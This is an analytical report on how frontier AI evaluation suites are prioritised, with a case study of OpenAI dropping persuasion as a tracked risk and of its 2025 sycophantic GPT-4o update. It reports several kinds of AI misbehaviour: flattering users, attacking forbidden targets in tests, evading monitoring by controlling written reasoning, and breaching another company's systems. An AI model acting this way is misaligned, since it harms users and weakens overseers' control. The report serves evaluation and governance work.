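# Who should decide what a frontier AI evaluation suite measures

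## What an evaluation suite is and which decisions shape it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and which can write software, browse the web and do office work. A developer cannot work out in advance everything such a model will be able to do, or how it will behave once many people use it, so people test it. In a frontier AI evaluation, someone gives the model a defined set of tasks or situations, records what it does and scores the record. An evaluation suite is the full set of evaluations that an organization runs on a model to inform a decision, such as whether to release it.

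Testing is called first-party evaluation if that body is the model's developer, and third-party evaluation if it is anyone else, such as a government institute or an independent research group. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that over 100 experts worked on, describes two common formats. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard score, which makes models comparable. In red-teaming, people or automated tools act as adversaries and look for failures, adapting their approach to the model they are testing. Because the approach is flexible, red teams with different members or instructions may find different things.

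### What the tests measure, and what people do with the results

Some tests measure what a model can do, others what it tends to do, and others whether the safeguards around it work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post published two days before the model's release, includes an example of each.

The capability test was ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that some of the material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

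For a behaviour test, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and placed forbidden targets within reach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. With the usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden targets in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. The safeguard test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed requests for hacking help, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. (Refusal is one layer of several. Separate filters also check the traffic.)

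OpenAI acted on these results. On August 7, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety policy. By September 1, the company had concluded that Astra had reached that level. In the weeks between, it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections, and it decided to give the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the same testing also found Astra better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which makes the model harder to monitor.

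Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments partly rely on evaluations for highly consequential decisions about releases. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the scores are also used as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how far anyone can rely on capability assessments for decisions about risk. Part of the difficulty is that completing a dangerous task proves a model can do it, but failing may only mean the model lacked the right tools or prompts. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a common type of memory flaw. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited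 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

### Five choices behind a suite

An evaluation suite is used to turn a worry, such as "this model might help criminals", into a number that informs a decision. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes this process as a chain that starts with what could go wrong and ends with whether to deploy or block the model. The process involves five choices: which risks count, which measurable task stands in for each risk, what score triggers action, how to divide the effort, and who may change the list.

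Developers disagree about which risks count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to speed up AI research. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers' frameworks focus on similar areas, but the chipmaker NVIDIA also covers unlawful discrimination at scale, and the Canadian developer Cohere covers child sexual exploitation.

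Evaluators have to choose a stand-in task, or proxy, because they usually cannot test the real harm. They cannot let a model attack a power grid to see whether it succeeds. Writing exploits in a laboratory, for example, is a proxy for attacking a hospital. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that the institute may use proxies for this reason and must then show, with help from specialists, that each one tracks the danger. A suite that identifies the right risk can still measure it badly if its proxy does not.

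Setting the score that triggers action can be just as hard. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets it at roughly a doubling of the rate of progress, and the company reworded the definition in April 2026 and again in July because it kept proving ambiguous. The policy in force before these changes also had a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not crossed this lower threshold, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

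Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to give each risk, because tests differ greatly in the resources they need and time spent on one risk is not available for another. The AI Security Institute describes a pilot scheme with three tiers: automated tests that take a few days, a mix of automated and manual work that takes one to two weeks, and intensive expert testing that can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend a similar approach for the European Union and apply it to hacking. One of their three candidate methods, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the lines of code that contain planted flaws. It takes few resources, and a model that fails even with that help is unlikely to be dangerous, but success is weak evidence of danger.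 Another, CyberGym, covers many more flaws under realistic conditions and takes the most resources. A regulator could require the less demanding method first and move up only if the results call for it. Evaluators can also allocate effort by ranking harms. OpenAI puts biological evaluations ahead of chemical ones because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results to represent the whole category.

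Finally, someone has the authority to write and revise a company's policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

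This report is about priority-setting, which means choosing which risks and behaviours a suite covers and how much effort each gets. Setting priorities takes different skills from writing or running the tests. Someone who can build an excellent hacking test has no special authority on whether hacking deserves more of the budget than biased hiring advice does.

### Why the list depends on values

Researchers can estimate how often a model gives biased advice or how much it helps a novice with laboratory work, but they cannot measure how many cases of biased treatment weigh as much as a small chance of mass death. In its framework, OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for events that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company says it set the threshold that high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.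 That is a respectable reason, but no experiment could show that the threshold should be thousands of people rather than hundreds.

Mougan and colleagues, whose two lead authors work at the European Commission's AI Office, reach a similar conclusion about effort. They want much better measurement of what each test reveals and costs, but still expect the final balance to require a "normative judgment" about what ought to matter. Abdu and Jacobs go further, arguing that evaluations appear technical but hide political decisions. In their view, treating evaluation as entirely technical gives AI experts authority over subjects such as civil rights and privacy, where other people are the experts.

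Even careful reviewers have to choose what to leave out. The 2026 edition of the report by Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Its chair says the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, to concentrate on risks at the frontier and to complement other bodies' work. The evidence on privacy did not weaken between the two editions, and readers who care most about privacy may not accept that explanation.

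An invented example shows how much can depend on a single value judgment. Suppose a body has five candidate tests, including one for flattery (the model telling users what they want to hear). Each test costs the same, and the body has money for three. Its staff score every risk from 0 to 10 for severity (how bad one case would be) and for frequency (how often cases occur), and everybody agrees on the scores. To rank the tests, the staff multiply each score by a weight and add the two results.

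| Candidate test (invented) | Severity | Frequency | Total with weights of 0.8 on severity, 0.2 on frequency | Total with weights of 0.2 on severity, 0.8 on frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon help | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Cyberattack | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Manipulation | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Biased treatment | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Flattery | 3 | 10 | 4.4 | 8.6 |

If severity gets most of the weight, the suite measures bioweapon help, cyberattack and manipulation. Reversing the weights replaces the first two with flattery and biased treatment, so whoever sets the weights decides what the suite measures.

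Even moderate views can flip the result. A severity weight of 0.49 produces the suite with flattery and biased treatment, while a weight of 0.58 produces the one with bioweapons and cyberattacks. Two reasonable people who both say that severity and frequency matter "about equally" could therefore end up with suites that share only one test out of three. If the staff instead multiply severity by frequency, as one would to estimate total harm, they get manipulation, cyberattack and biased treatment, and bioweapon help comes last by a wide margin. Whoever drew up the five candidates also influenced the result, since no formula can select a risk that is missing from the list.

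### Who might choose, and how to judge the choice

In the simplest arrangement, a model's developer decides what its own evaluations cover. Anthropic works this way, though its policy requires it to publish regular risk reports that state its criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes these reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

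Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgments. In one version, the Delphi method, a panel answers a series of questionnaires and works towards a consensus. In crowdsourcing, many people respond to an open call to propose, write or rank test content. Under a regulator mandate, a law, code or government body sets out what developers must test. Since August 2025, for example, EU law has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, a legal term for large-scale risks specific to such models. In red-team discovery, people or tools probe a model without starting from a fixed list, and what they find becomes a test. Real suites often mix these methods, and AI systems might also take over some of the choices.

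Coverage is one of three yardsticks for comparing them. A coverage gap is a risk or behaviour that matters for the decision but that no test in the suite measures. Some gaps are deliberate, because money ran out or another body already tests for the risk. Others exist because nobody thought of the danger. Barnett and Thiergart regard this as a basic limit on all evaluation, since attackers and AI systems may exploit routes that the evaluators never considered. Running the existing tests more thoroughly does not close such a gap.

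Another criterion is capture, which occurs when a party with a stake in the results influences the list of tests to serve itself. Abdu and Jacobs draw on the history of technical standards, where companies have tried to steer standards by funding the research behind them and influencing who sits on the committees. Large firms have also pushed for complicated standards that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Capture can occur even if no one cheats on a test. A company can report honest scores on a list that happens to omit its weak points, and a government with a political agenda could do the same.

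The last is legitimacy, which means that the people affected have good reason to accept the choice. That reason can be who took part, how they made the choice, or how well the resulting suite works. Abdu and Jacobs describe technical standards as earning acceptance through expertise and procedure. The International Organization for Standardization has formal votes, rules for balanced representation and a process for dealing with objections. Most AI evaluations have nothing comparable. The AI Security Institute appeals instead to independence, arguing that outside evaluators have legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

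These criteria can conflict. The institute also asks for regular technical discussions with the developer's teams, because they have the most experience with the model. These discussions probably improve coverage, but they also give the developer a chance to influence what the outside evaluators look for.

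## OpenAI's removal of persuasion and its missing test for flattery

OpenAI chooses which dangers its tests cover, and it has published enough about two of those choices for outsiders to follow them. On April 15, 2025, the company removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks. Nine days later, it began releasing a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. Its review of that version had included no test for flattery.

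### Persuasion as a tracked risk

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four tracked categories: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI described them as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

OpenAI graded persuasion by comparing a model with human persuaders. A "low" model could write content about as convincing as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one could match a typical newspaper op-ed. A "high" model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Strong persuasion usually takes people a lot of work, and OpenAI worried that a model could produce it at almost no cost.

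OpenAI could release a model only if its grade was "medium" or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if its grade was "high" or lower. A model able to swing elections would therefore have stayed unreleased until safeguards lowered its grade, even if it couldn't help hackers or bioterrorists.

### The five criteria

In the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on a framework from Meta:

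1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would reach OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm", with casualties in the thousands or economic losses in the hundreds of billions.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools that existed before frontier AI (OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline).
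5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but it did not say which criterion they fail. It probably meant severity, because the same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm. A propaganda campaign could change who governs a country without directly killing anyone or costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and the definition includes no measure of political damage. OpenAI also argued that many persuasion problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". That argument better fits a failure to meet the fifth criterion, which requires harm to be irremediable, because society could repair the damage.

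The other criteria offer less support for OpenAI's decision to remove persuasion. Its own 2023 document described how persuasive text could alter elections, so the risk was plausible by the company's account. The risk was new because AI changed the cost of persuasion, which the "net new" criterion explicitly takes into account. The difficulty of measuring persuasion is a more serious problem for keeping it, though OpenAI did not cite this.

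The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that only the fifth criterion on the list could technically explain the exclusion. He accepts part of its reasoning, that there is good reason to leave out a harm people can deal with after it starts. But he thinks persuasion could be an exception, because people under a model's influence might not want to undo what it had done. A sufficiently persuasive model could even convince its testers that it was not very persuasive. He believes OpenAI was thinking of mundane, reversible harms, such as ordinary propaganda, and was not taking the more extreme possibilities seriously.

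### What OpenAI offered instead

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI stopped assessing persuasion before release and assigned it to other parts of its safety work, including the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse such as covert influence operations. In the framework itself, it also expressed support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

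Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people under authoritarian governments. A threshold based only on total deaths and dollars cannot reflect that difference. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, wondered whether OpenAI was just pursuing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their systems approached them.

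Etzioni offered no evidence about OpenAI's motives, and the published documents do not show what they were. The arrangement is a problem even if the motives were good, because OpenAI wrote the criteria, judged persuasion against them, and sells the product that a bad result would have held back. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, so outsiders cannot check the judgment or tell what evidence would reverse it.

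### Harms that are hard to measure

The best defence of the change came from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously. He argued that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than the danger of a chemical attack or a hack. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious uses through the terms of service.

He has a point. Researchers can measure whether a conversation with a chatbot changes someone's mind, and Goldman and Kahn mention work at Cornell and MIT in which such conversations got people to question conspiracy theories. But the same skill can also spread falsehoods, so a high score is hard to interpret. And no laboratory can stage a national election, with months of campaigning and opponents who answer back, to test whether a model would change the result. A company that blocked releases based on a poor proxy might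 hold back harmless models and release dangerous ones.

This is a good reason to require measurability before a test can block a release, but a much weaker reason to stop tracking a risk. A company that tracks only the harms it can already measure ignores their size when deciding what to track. Harms with mature tests get more attention, and the others stay hard to measure because nobody has to develop tests for them.

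OpenAI's partial solution to this problem was to create Research Categories in the 2025 framework, for capabilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It included nuclear and radiological weapons, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and promised to prioritize research on the risk because of its severity. It did not make persuasion a Research Category. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities, but without the periodic review by its Safety Advisory Group that Research Categories receive. Mowshowitz, who had praised the 2023 framework for including persuasion, objected to this as well.

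### Manipulation returns through the law

In May 2026 the subject reappeared in a second policy, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four systemic risks that the EU code requires companies to assess: cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as risks from the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes.

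The threshold for harm is also much lower. The new framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. If the older framework's "thousands" means at least 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion, its threshold is 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for money. Neither threshold measures damage to a democracy. The new document includes manipulation because it is a named category, regardless of how many deaths it causes.

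OpenAI has developed its manipulation category much less than the other three. Each of those has three tiers of increasing danger, with examples, although most of the tiers for loss of control are still exploratory. Manipulation has no tiers, only a paragraph in which OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory due to its nascency". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, but says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It believes that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

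Monitoring can reveal influence operations that laboratory tests can't, because an operation may spread innocent-looking requests across many accounts. But by the time a company spots the pattern in real traffic, the operation is already under way. The missing tiers matter too, because OpenAI reviews the tiers for each risk when it decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. Without them, there is no stated level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would delay a release. OpenAI's claim that the field is too new is also odd, since it had already published four levels of persuasive ability in 2023.

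Mowshowitz noted in May 2025 that comparable frameworks at other companies did not include persuasion. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

The older Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside the new Frontier Governance Framework. When OpenAI (2026) announced the new framework, it called the older one the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in the policy it wrote for regulators but not among the severe risks it tracks by choice. Outside experts may advise on the new framework, but only senior staff and the internal Safety Advisory Group can propose changes, and the legal department oversees the process.

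In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was again rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says the plan will bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment, and promises to involve outside organizations. It does not list persuasion among its reasons for the change.

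### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI had moved its handling of persuasion to the Model Spec, among other places. The Model Spec also discouraged sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good. In April 2025 the company learned that this rule achieved little without a test for sycophancy.

At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update that the company rolled out on April 24 and 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for example for users with poor mental health.

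OpenAI refines its models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this reward probably pushed the model towards agreeing with them. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

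The updated model then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What OpenAI examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness, using prepared datasets | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff who talked with it | Some testers felt that something was slightly off, but the checks did not explicitly flag sycophancy |
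| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who received the new version | The users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's launch tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The gap was avoidable, because OpenAI knew about the danger. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms people using the product normally. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to follow progress than to stop launches. It also admitted that people's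 use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

The expert testers came closest to catching the flattery. Some were concerned about the model's tone and style, which in hindsight may have been the same problem. OpenAI then had to choose between their subjective impressions and the positive results from the evaluations and the A/B test. It chose to launch, and later called this "the wrong call".

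An A/B test based on approval cannot reliably detect sycophancy, because a sycophantic model wins approval it does not deserve. OpenAI had also just trained the model partly on the same kind of approval, so the good A/B result largely confirmed that the training had worked and was weak evidence that the change was good for people. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were at least independent of the thumbs-up button.

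OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Feedback from users, who had earlier helped get the update approved, helped expose the problem after the launch, probably because a few days of real conversations revealed things that a rating of a single answer could not.

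OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on proxy measurements or human impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give spot checks more weight and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. It conceded that stating goals in the Model Spec was not enough, because "they need to be backed by strong evals". The same reasoning applies to persuasion. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had moved persuasion from a framework with release thresholds to the Model Spec and rules on use.

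### What OpenAI measures in 2026

OpenAI's published tests now cover some of the harms that the GPT-4o update made worse. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the ChatGPT models OpenAI released on August 6, includes tests that use long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad answers about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% and the model it replaced scored 98.9%, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also reports on emotional reliance among users under 18, where Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

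These are useful proxies, but they measure something narrower than sycophancy. A model can praise a terrible business plan without making the user emotionally dependent on the model. The August report has separate sections on jailbreaks, health advice and factual errors, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may well run the sycophancy tests it promised, but readers cannot tell from that report how sycophancy changes from one model to the next.

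Tests and live results also conflicted at the August launch. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policies rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and it said it would investigate the discrepancy. This decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult and did not represent normal use, and the online experiments tracked bad responses instead of user approval. Still, OpenAI had again received a warning before launch and given more weight to reassuring results from real users.

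OpenAI has continued to develop the written rule. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the latest version warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they need its abilities most. Under that passage, the model should consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately, without deciding for them. Testing for that would be harder than counting compliments, since an evaluator would need some idea of what each user would want on reflection.

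## Two counts of what evaluations leave out

OpenAI published an account of its missing sycophancy test, but most coverage gaps go unreported. Researchers look for them by comparing published tests with a list of what someone thinks developers should test. Two teams did this in 2025 and had nearly opposite complaints. One found that developers were reporting less about bias and environmental impact. The other found that popular benchmarks contained tens of thousands of questions on bias and factual errors, but very few on weapons or loss of control.

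### What developers report about social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, plus 248 later sources, most of them from third parties. They looked for seven social impacts: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental effects, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

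Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the sources on how much detail they gave about each impact.

| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing specific |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "We check for X" |
| 2 | A concrete result, such as a benchmark score, but little about the method |
| 3 | Enough about the method and context for readers to understand the result |

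For environmental and financial costs, a source could also earn a 1 by naming the hardware or computing time, since others could use that to estimate the cost. A second volunteer independently scored 390 of the items, and the two scores were identical for 85% of them.

Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the team gathered its sources. The team scored every release report on all seven impacts, so a report that didn't cover privacy got a zero for privacy. It found third-party studies by searching for each topic, so a study of bias got a score for bias but no zero for omitting carbon emissions. The 0.77 also includes reports that developers published later, which tended to be more thorough. The release reports alone average about 0.56. Counting only the impacts that each release report addressed raises that average to about 1.7. Third parties still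 give more detail by this measure, but the gap is half as large.

Half of the 186 release reports had nothing on sensitive content, two thirds had nothing on bias, and 83% had nothing on privacy. Only 15, or 8%, had anything on data and moderation labour, and the team had no third-party scores for it. An outsider can test a released model for bias, but can't find out from the model how much a contractor paid its moderators.

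Reporting on environmental impact has clearly declined. It averaged 2 or more in the middle of 2022 and stayed below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. The trend for bias is less certain. The average fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third, though that quarter included only 11 models. Newer companies that report little could explain some of the decline, but established developers also began reporting less. Meta published detailed bias evaluations with OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely with its most recent release in the study.

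### Why the reports got thinner

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop or evaluate models. Five worked at companies, and the rest at non-profits, universities and a civil society group. One company employee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The employee added that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another company employee said that firms had stopped reporting on the environment because it had become a "touchy subject" and they didn't want to look bad.

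A university researcher added that companies concentrate on toxic output because their risk management already covers it. This fits the scores, since sensitive content was the impact sources reported most consistently. Sensitive content may also be easier to measure.

Some interviewees blamed a lack of good methods. That is plausible for privacy and labour, but it is a poor explanation for the decline in reporting on environmental impacts, which companies were able to report in 2022. Still, ten anonymous interviews can't establish why an industry changed, and the remarks about business metrics and the political climate came from one person.

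The scores measure what companies report about their testing. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing gets a zero, while one that describes a bad test in detail can get a 3. The team also excluded evaluations by the AI Security Institute and by the independent groups METR and Apollo Research, because those evaluations mostly cover subjects outside the seven impacts, such as biosecurity. Anthropic's release reports averaged 0.51, but that number doesn't measure how well the company tests for bioweapons risks.

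### Benchmark questions and the EU's list

The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the law, lists capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that might cause systemic risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many benchmark questions test each one.

They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, then analyzed six benchmarks containing 194,955 questions in total. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias, supplied nine in ten of the questions. The others were Big Bench Hard, CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. The companies' documents had not mentioned Humanity's Last Exam.

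An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with every capability and propensity it appeared to test. Human experts checked the labels by labelling a sample of 597 questions themselves. The model scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

The team calculated each category's share of the relevant questions within each benchmark, then averaged the shares across the six benchmarks so that MMLU would not dominate the result. Hallucination (stating false information as fact) averaged 61.6% and unreliable performance 31.2%. One question can have several labels, so the shares can add up to more than 100%. Among nearly 195,000 questions, 31 concerned offensive hacking, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 5 concerned autonomy. None tested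 whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or carry out AI research, or whether it tended to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems.

The hallucination figure is inflated. Gemini labeled 88,648 MMLU questions as testing hallucination because a model that answers a factual question wrongly has stated something false. That standard would also cover almost any history exam. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that MMLU tests hallucination only incidentally and that its questions can't distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that is making something up.

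The human check is also weak evidence for the zeros, because a sample of 597 questions from this collection would probably contain few or no questions on autonomy or weapons. Good overall agreement therefore doesn't show that Gemini would recognize one. The zeros are still believable because these benchmarks are written quizzes, and a proper test of self-replication has to give the model a computer and somewhere to copy itself.

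But the choice of benchmarks largely settled the result in advance. The team found in its review that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio, a biosecurity test, but the team left it out of its final six benchmarks. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, cites a survey of 144 safety datasets, some of them on power-seeking and sycophancy.

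Prandi and colleagues reply that they deliberately studied the benchmarks companies disclose most often, and that confidential tests by outside groups do little for public accountability. This is a fair defence of their narrower conclusion that general benchmarks can't show compliance with the Code. But it doesn't support their suggestion that developers are "flying blind" about dangerous capabilities, because the study did not cover the tests developers use for those capabilities.

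Different people's decisions also led to the gaps that the two studies found. Companies decide what to put in their release reports, so the gaps that Reuel and colleagues found partly reflect companies' priorities. Academics wrote most of the six benchmarks before the Code existed, for purposes such as measuring general knowledge. Companies then adopted them because they made models easy to compare, and nobody designed the collection to cover the EU's risks.

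### What the specialized tests cover

Specialized tests fill some of these gaps. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity as a fairly mature field, with tests of offensive hacking and of a model's resistance to hidden malicious instructions. Tests for manipulation were at an early stage. In one, OpenAI's MakeMePay, an AI tries to persuade another to transfer money. For loss of control, his main example is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. This is a useful measure of autonomy, but an agent that can work alone for hours may still be easy to shut down.

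Some developers test the capabilities that scored zero. OpenAI and Anthropic both test for AI research ability. OpenAI also tests how well Astra can control its written reasoning, which is relevant to evading oversight. Vanschoren's short survey does not mention any test of self-replication.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, from the organization EuroSafeAI in September 2026, responds more directly to the complaint about missing benchmarks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four required risks and used 1,188 items from them to grade 18 models. They also rewrote the items and placed them in realistic work situations, in case models had memorized the originals.

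The table compares how much material each team found for the four risks. The EuroSafeAI column leaves out three benchmarks that appear on the dashboard but do not affect the grades.

| Risk in the EU Code | Share of the questions that Prandi and colleagues linked to it | Entries that count towards the EuroSafeAI grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% | 2 |
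| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 3 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 11 |

Manipulation seems to be the best-covered risk in both counts, which is odd for a field that Vanschoren calls immature. It ranks so high because both counts include tests that don't measure a model's ability to manipulate people. Prandi and colleagues counted every question on hallucination or bias as evidence about manipulation, but only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. The EuroSafeAI team included tests of whether a model agrees with authoritarian statements or rates autocratic leaders too favourably. Those results are worth knowing, but a model's political views don't show how well it can persuade people.

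The grade for loss of control depends on a single multiple-choice questionnaire about whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. This touches on collusion, but only through the model's answers about what it would do. The law doesn't settle whether that is enough. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) points out that neither the EU Code nor California's law on frontier AI defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight.

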